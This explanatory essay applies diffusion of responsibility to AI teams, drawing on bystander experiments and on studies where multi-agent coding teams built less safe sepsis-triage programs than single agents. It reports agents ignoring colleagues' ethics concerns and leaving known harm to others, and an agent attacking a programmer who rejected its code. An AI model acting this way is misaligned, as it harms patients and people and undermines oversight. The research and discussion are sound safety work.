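When any of five people could stop the refund agent, the calculated chance that at least one would do so was 83%. That calculation assumed that each person is as likely to act when four colleagues are watching as when alone. Psychologists have reason to doubt this assumption, because people in a group may each leave a problem to the others, an effect called diffusion of responsibility.

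### A seizure over the intercom

In 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané published an experiment in which students in New York each sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom. They heard another student begin to choke and say he was having a seizure, though his voice was a recording. Some students believed nobody else could hear him, while others believed one or four more students could.

| Other listeners, as the student believed | Went for help before the seizure ended | Average time taken |
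|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds |

The students who stayed in their rooms weren't indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right.

If five listeners each have a 31% chance of going for help in time and decide independently, the chance that at least one goes is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. A lone listener had an 85% chance, so adding four listeners would not have made the victim more likely to get help. By the same logic, one engineer who knows that nobody else is watching the refund agent may protect customers as well as five who share the job. The experiment was small, though, with only 13 students tested at each of the smallest and largest group sizes.

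Later research found that the bystander effect depends on the situation. *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* cites a meta-analysis that found a weaker effect when people thought the situation was dangerous or the attacker was still there. In violent emergencies, other people's presence can make someone more likely to help. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites security-camera footage from three countries in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten incidents. In *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence*, a Spanish study of more than 1,500 people, those who imagined other witnesses rated a bystander's responsibility slightly lower but were about as willing to help.

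A fault in an AI system is probably more like an emergency heard over an intercom than a street fight, because the signs are ambiguous, the victims are out of sight, and engineers may not know what their colleagues are doing about it.

### One manager and eight coders

AI agents that work in teams can also each leave a problem for the others to handle. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model on business tasks. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, tended to leave ethics out. When other agents raised concerns by email, their colleagues ignored the concerns and then stopped writing to those agents.

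Some of the same researchers then looked for a remedy in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). They used teams of one manager agent and eight coding agents. The manager split a software project into eight parts and gave one to each coder. For comparison, a single agent did the whole project. They ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

In the main task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the finished program on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and the instructions said that a missed case was fatal. The agents knew that they had two goals:

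- catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases
- keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient or less

No program could both catch 95% of the cases and stay within a budget of $1,000 a patient. Catching 95% would require treating at least 27 patients, and even if the program treated nobody else, the average cost would be $1,445. The budget pays for only 14 treatments, so a program that kept to it would miss at least half of the cases. Each team therefore had to choose how much safety to give up.

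On three of the models, the teams' programs missed many more sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model, a team's program caught roughly 17 fewer of the 28 sepsis patients, a gap of about 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 points with Opus 4.1 and 1 point with Sonnet 4.6, so using a stronger model did not remove the problem.

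The researchers tried several ways to close the gap. The last column shows how many more percentage points of sepsis cases each arrangement caught than an ordinary team, averaged over the five models. A single agent caught 24 points more.

| Arrangement | How it worked | Gain over an ordinary team |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone responsible | Every coder was personally responsible for the whole system's safety and had to fix any problem it saw | Ineffective |
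| Escalation | Coders had to take safety concerns to the manager, who decided what to do | Ineffective |
| Review | Another agent had to approve each part, in some versions with instructions to check the whole system's safety | Ineffective |
| Group chat | All nine agents could discuss the work and raise problems | 13 points |
| Safety document | The manager wrote down the whole system's safety requirements before dividing the work | 15 points |
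| Named safety lead | One coder answered for the finished system's safety and could change any part of it | 26 points |
| Lead and document | Both of the above | 32 points |

Only the combination of lead and document reliably brought teams back to the single agent's level on all five models. It also worked in the worst tenth of runs, which matters more for safety than the average does. The lead alone was less dependable, making no difference with Opus 4.1 and recovering about two-thirds of the gap with Opus 4.7.

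### Why the lead needed a document

When everyone was responsible, all eight coders could fix anything, yet the gap remained, so the power to change the system was not enough by itself. Under escalation, a manager agent was clearly in charge, but it could only read the project's files and had to wait for a coder to notice a problem. The safety lead had a duty to check the finished system and could repair whatever it found. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test these differences separately, so they can't say which mattered most.

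Another Claude model read the records of each run and noted whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, seen that it missed sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than single agents. Some agents saw the harm but said a colleague should deal with it, or argued that it didn't need fixing.

The researchers then compared runs with the same record of testing, discovery and repair. In those runs, the single agent's 24-point advantage over a team shrank to 4 points, and the lead's 26-point gain shrank to 6. This suggests the lead helped mainly by making sure somebody tested the whole program and acted on the result.

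The document's 15-point gain shrank only to 14 points. Teams with a document didn't test more often, so it must have helped in another way. The researchers think it made each coder more cautious in its own part, for example by treating a patient when the signs were unclear. If so, the lead and the document would work well together, because the lead catches mistakes in the finished program and the document prevents some of them earlier.

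This explanation is less certain than the gains. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the testing and repairs, so something else that occurred alongside them may have improved safety. The model that read the records also had access to each run's outcome, which could bias its findings. It had to support every finding with an exact quotation, which limits this bias but may not remove it.

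A higher safety score on this task doesn't necessarily mean a better program. A program that treated all 100 patients would catch every sepsis case, at $4,000 a patient. With Mythos Preview, teams with a lead and a document caught about 25 percentage points more of the cases than a single agent without a safety reminder, but they will generally have spent more. The study shows that a named lead can make a team give safety more weight, but not that a hospital would want that much caution.

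### The news and consulting tasks

In a second task, the agents built a program that recommends 50 news articles. Misinformation attracted the most readers, so the teams again had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation. Teams fell short of the single agent by about 3 points with Mythos Preview and by 12 to 17 points with the other models. Using the lead and document together was again the most reliable remedy, although teams with Opus 4.6 still fell 8 points short.

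The lead alone raised the safety score by 1.5 points on average, which could easily be chance, while the document alone raised it by 5. Diffusion of responsibility explained little of the gap on this task. In ordinary teams, some agent noticed the harm in about 7% of runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task. A missed sepsis case shows up as a wrong answer in a test, but an agent can look at a list of popular articles without seeing anything wrong. A lead can only fix what it recognises as a problem, so a company that appoints one must also define what counts as harm.

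The tasks in the third set were to write consulting proposals, some harmless and others ethically doubtful, such as one for predatory lending. The teams had 11 or 12 agents, and the lead was an ethics specialist outside the normal chain of command with authority over the whole team. With Opus 4.1, this lead alone raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's, and adding the document raised it further. Opus 4.7 teams also had some gaps, but the other models' gaps were smaller, so a lead had less to correct.

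Missing results make the consulting comparison harder to interpret. When the instructions put business first, up to 124 of 150 single-agent runs on one model had no score, mostly because the agent produced no proposal. Some of these may have been refusals, which would count in the single agent's favour. For Opus 4.7, where 81 runs were missing, the researchers checked the result in two other ways and still found a gap.

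All five models came from Anthropic, which also employs two of the researchers. In the earlier study, Shen and colleagues found no general gap for two OpenAI models. One scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and the other had trouble following the teamwork instructions. The remedy may therefore work differently, or be unnecessary, with another developer's models.

The results are also only a hint about how people would behave, because AI agents don't worry about promotion or about annoying a colleague whose work they rewrite. When the instructions made one coder the safety lead, the other seven didn't complain to senior management. Human colleagues might, so a human lead may lack authority despite having the title.

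### Ethics staff who could only persuade

Some of the 25 people whom Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* were in that position. The interviewees were mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and many companies were setting up ethics teams at the time. Product staff were usually friendly, but product managers controlled the time and money. Ethics workers could rarely require a change before a launch, so they had to persuade people. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help make a better product instead.

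One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to find a serious problem just before or after a launch and have to act as a whistle-blower without any protection. He thought companies put this pressure on people who were often too junior to make such decisions, in effect making them responsible for problems they had no authority to fix.

Frequent reorganisations made things worse. An intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier staff had tried. If a company names a safety owner and then moves that person to another project, the other engineers may still assume somebody is in charge.

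In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) found a different obstacle among engineers. Most of the 27 people they interviewed accepted that AI could cause harm but thought preventing it was somebody else's job. Software engineers build large systems from separate modules so that each person can work on one part without knowing the details of the rest. One man who built translation demonstrations from existing software didn't take full responsibility for that software, and thought the client who deployed the service was ultimately responsible. An engineer further from the customer compared himself to someone who makes machines for making pipe that a buyer then uses for gun barrels.

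The AI coders in the sepsis task behaved much like this, keeping to their own part of the program even when the whole program was failing. Neither group was unreasonable, since companies want engineers to respect each other's work, and an agent that rewrites things outside its job can also be dangerous. But when everyone keeps to their own part, someone needs to be responsible for the whole.

Both interview studies are several years old, and neither used a representative sample. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may have had more to complain about, but people with the worst experiences may have been too afraid to talk.

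More recent work suggests that conditions have improved, but not everywhere. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. Companies had made responsible AI work more professional and routine, and their staff knew more about it, but many practitioners lacked training and organisational support was uneven. Only two of the 161 studies included a controlled experiment, while 106 used interviews. Researchers therefore know very little about which way of assigning responsibility prevents harm, although they know a lot about what practitioners find difficult.

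Work that spans several companies is even harder to assign. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which suppliers can blame each other and few keep good enough records to show who was at fault. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) go further in *No One to Blame*, which draws on earlier literature and 27 interviews with AI professionals. They argue that some arrangements leave nobody who could answer for the harm unless the arrangement itself changes. In their main example, an agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw attacked a programmer after he rejected its code, and outsiders couldn't identify the person running it.

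Naming an owner in such a case could create a scapegoat. Suppose the retailer names a support manager as owner of the refund agent, but the supplier can change the model without telling her. She can't explain or prevent the agent's new mistakes. She needs a contract that requires the supplier to notify her of changes, and the power to switch the agent off if it doesn't.

### Three lines and who relies on whom

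Banks and many other companies divide responsibility for risk using the three lines model. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out how AI companies could apply it:

1. The people who build the product own its risks. At a research company, the first owner would be the researcher who leads the project, and above them the executive in charge of research.
2. Risk, legal and compliance staff advise the first line and challenge its decisions. A chief risk officer is the one person accountable for the risk management process.
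3. Internal auditors check the other two lines and report to the board, independently of management.

The model therefore has a named owner, but others supervise that owner. Schuett advises against splitting final responsibility between several executives, because each would then feel less responsible. He also thinks a large company should usually have its existing risk team cover AI instead of creating a separate team. When he wrote, he found no sign that leading AI companies had adopted the model, though the EU's Code of Practice has since called for a similar division of responsibility.

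The usual objection to extra lines of defense is that they let everyone be less careful. Schuett quotes critics who say that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The product team may test less carefully because the risk team will look at the results, and the risk team may assume that the product team has done the detailed work. Something similar apparently happened when Anthropic and its contractor each failed to check whether a test environment had internet access.

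Suppose a product team working alone catches 90% of dangerous faults, so 10% reach customers. The company then adds a risk team that catches 80% of the rest. If the product team works as carefully as before, only 2% of faults reach customers. But if each team relies on the other, and the product team catches only 70% of faults and the risk team only 60% of the rest, 12% reach customers, which is more than when the product team worked alone.

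A second check can still help even if it makes the product team less careful. In the example, if the risk team kept catching 80%, the product team's rate could fall from 90% to just above 50% and the two teams together would still catch more than the product team did alone. The company can reduce the danger of either team relaxing by giving them different work. If the product team tests the refund agent on ordinary claims and the risk team tries to cheat it, neither can assume that the other has already done its job.

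Schuett also notes that the second line may know too little to challenge the first, or see only what the first chooses to show it. It may also work so closely with the people making the profits that it starts to think like them, which is why reporting lines matter. He found no high-quality studies of whether the model reduces risk. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but this doesn't show that it works.

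### Sharing the right to stop

A company can name one safety owner and still let many people stop a system. The duty to look for problems is harder to share, because if five people have it, each can reasonably expect one of the others to run the tests.

At the retailer, the owner might be an engineer on the refund team who knows the agent well. Every week she runs complete refund claims through the agent, the payment system and the fraud check together, because each part can pass its own test while the combined system pays the wrong person. She may change any part or hold back a release. A shared written page lists what the agent must never do, such as reveal another customer's address. A deputy takes over when she is away, and her manager can't move her to another project until a successor has started.

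Naming one safety owner could also make her colleagues less watchful, because safety is now her job. The AI study recorded only whether at least one agent in a team tested the program, so it can't show whether the other coders did less once they had a lead. The owner may also be wrong, or too eager to launch to check carefully, so someone outside the team still needs to review her work.

A large company could test named ownership on its own staff. It could take 40 similar projects, name a safety owner in 20 chosen at random, and tell everyone in the other 20 that safety is a shared duty. After a month, it could plant the same harmless fault in each project and count how many teams in each group report it within a day. With so few projects, only a big difference would be convincing, such as 17 reports against 9. The company could also record who reported each fault, to see whether the owners'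 colleagues had stopped looking.
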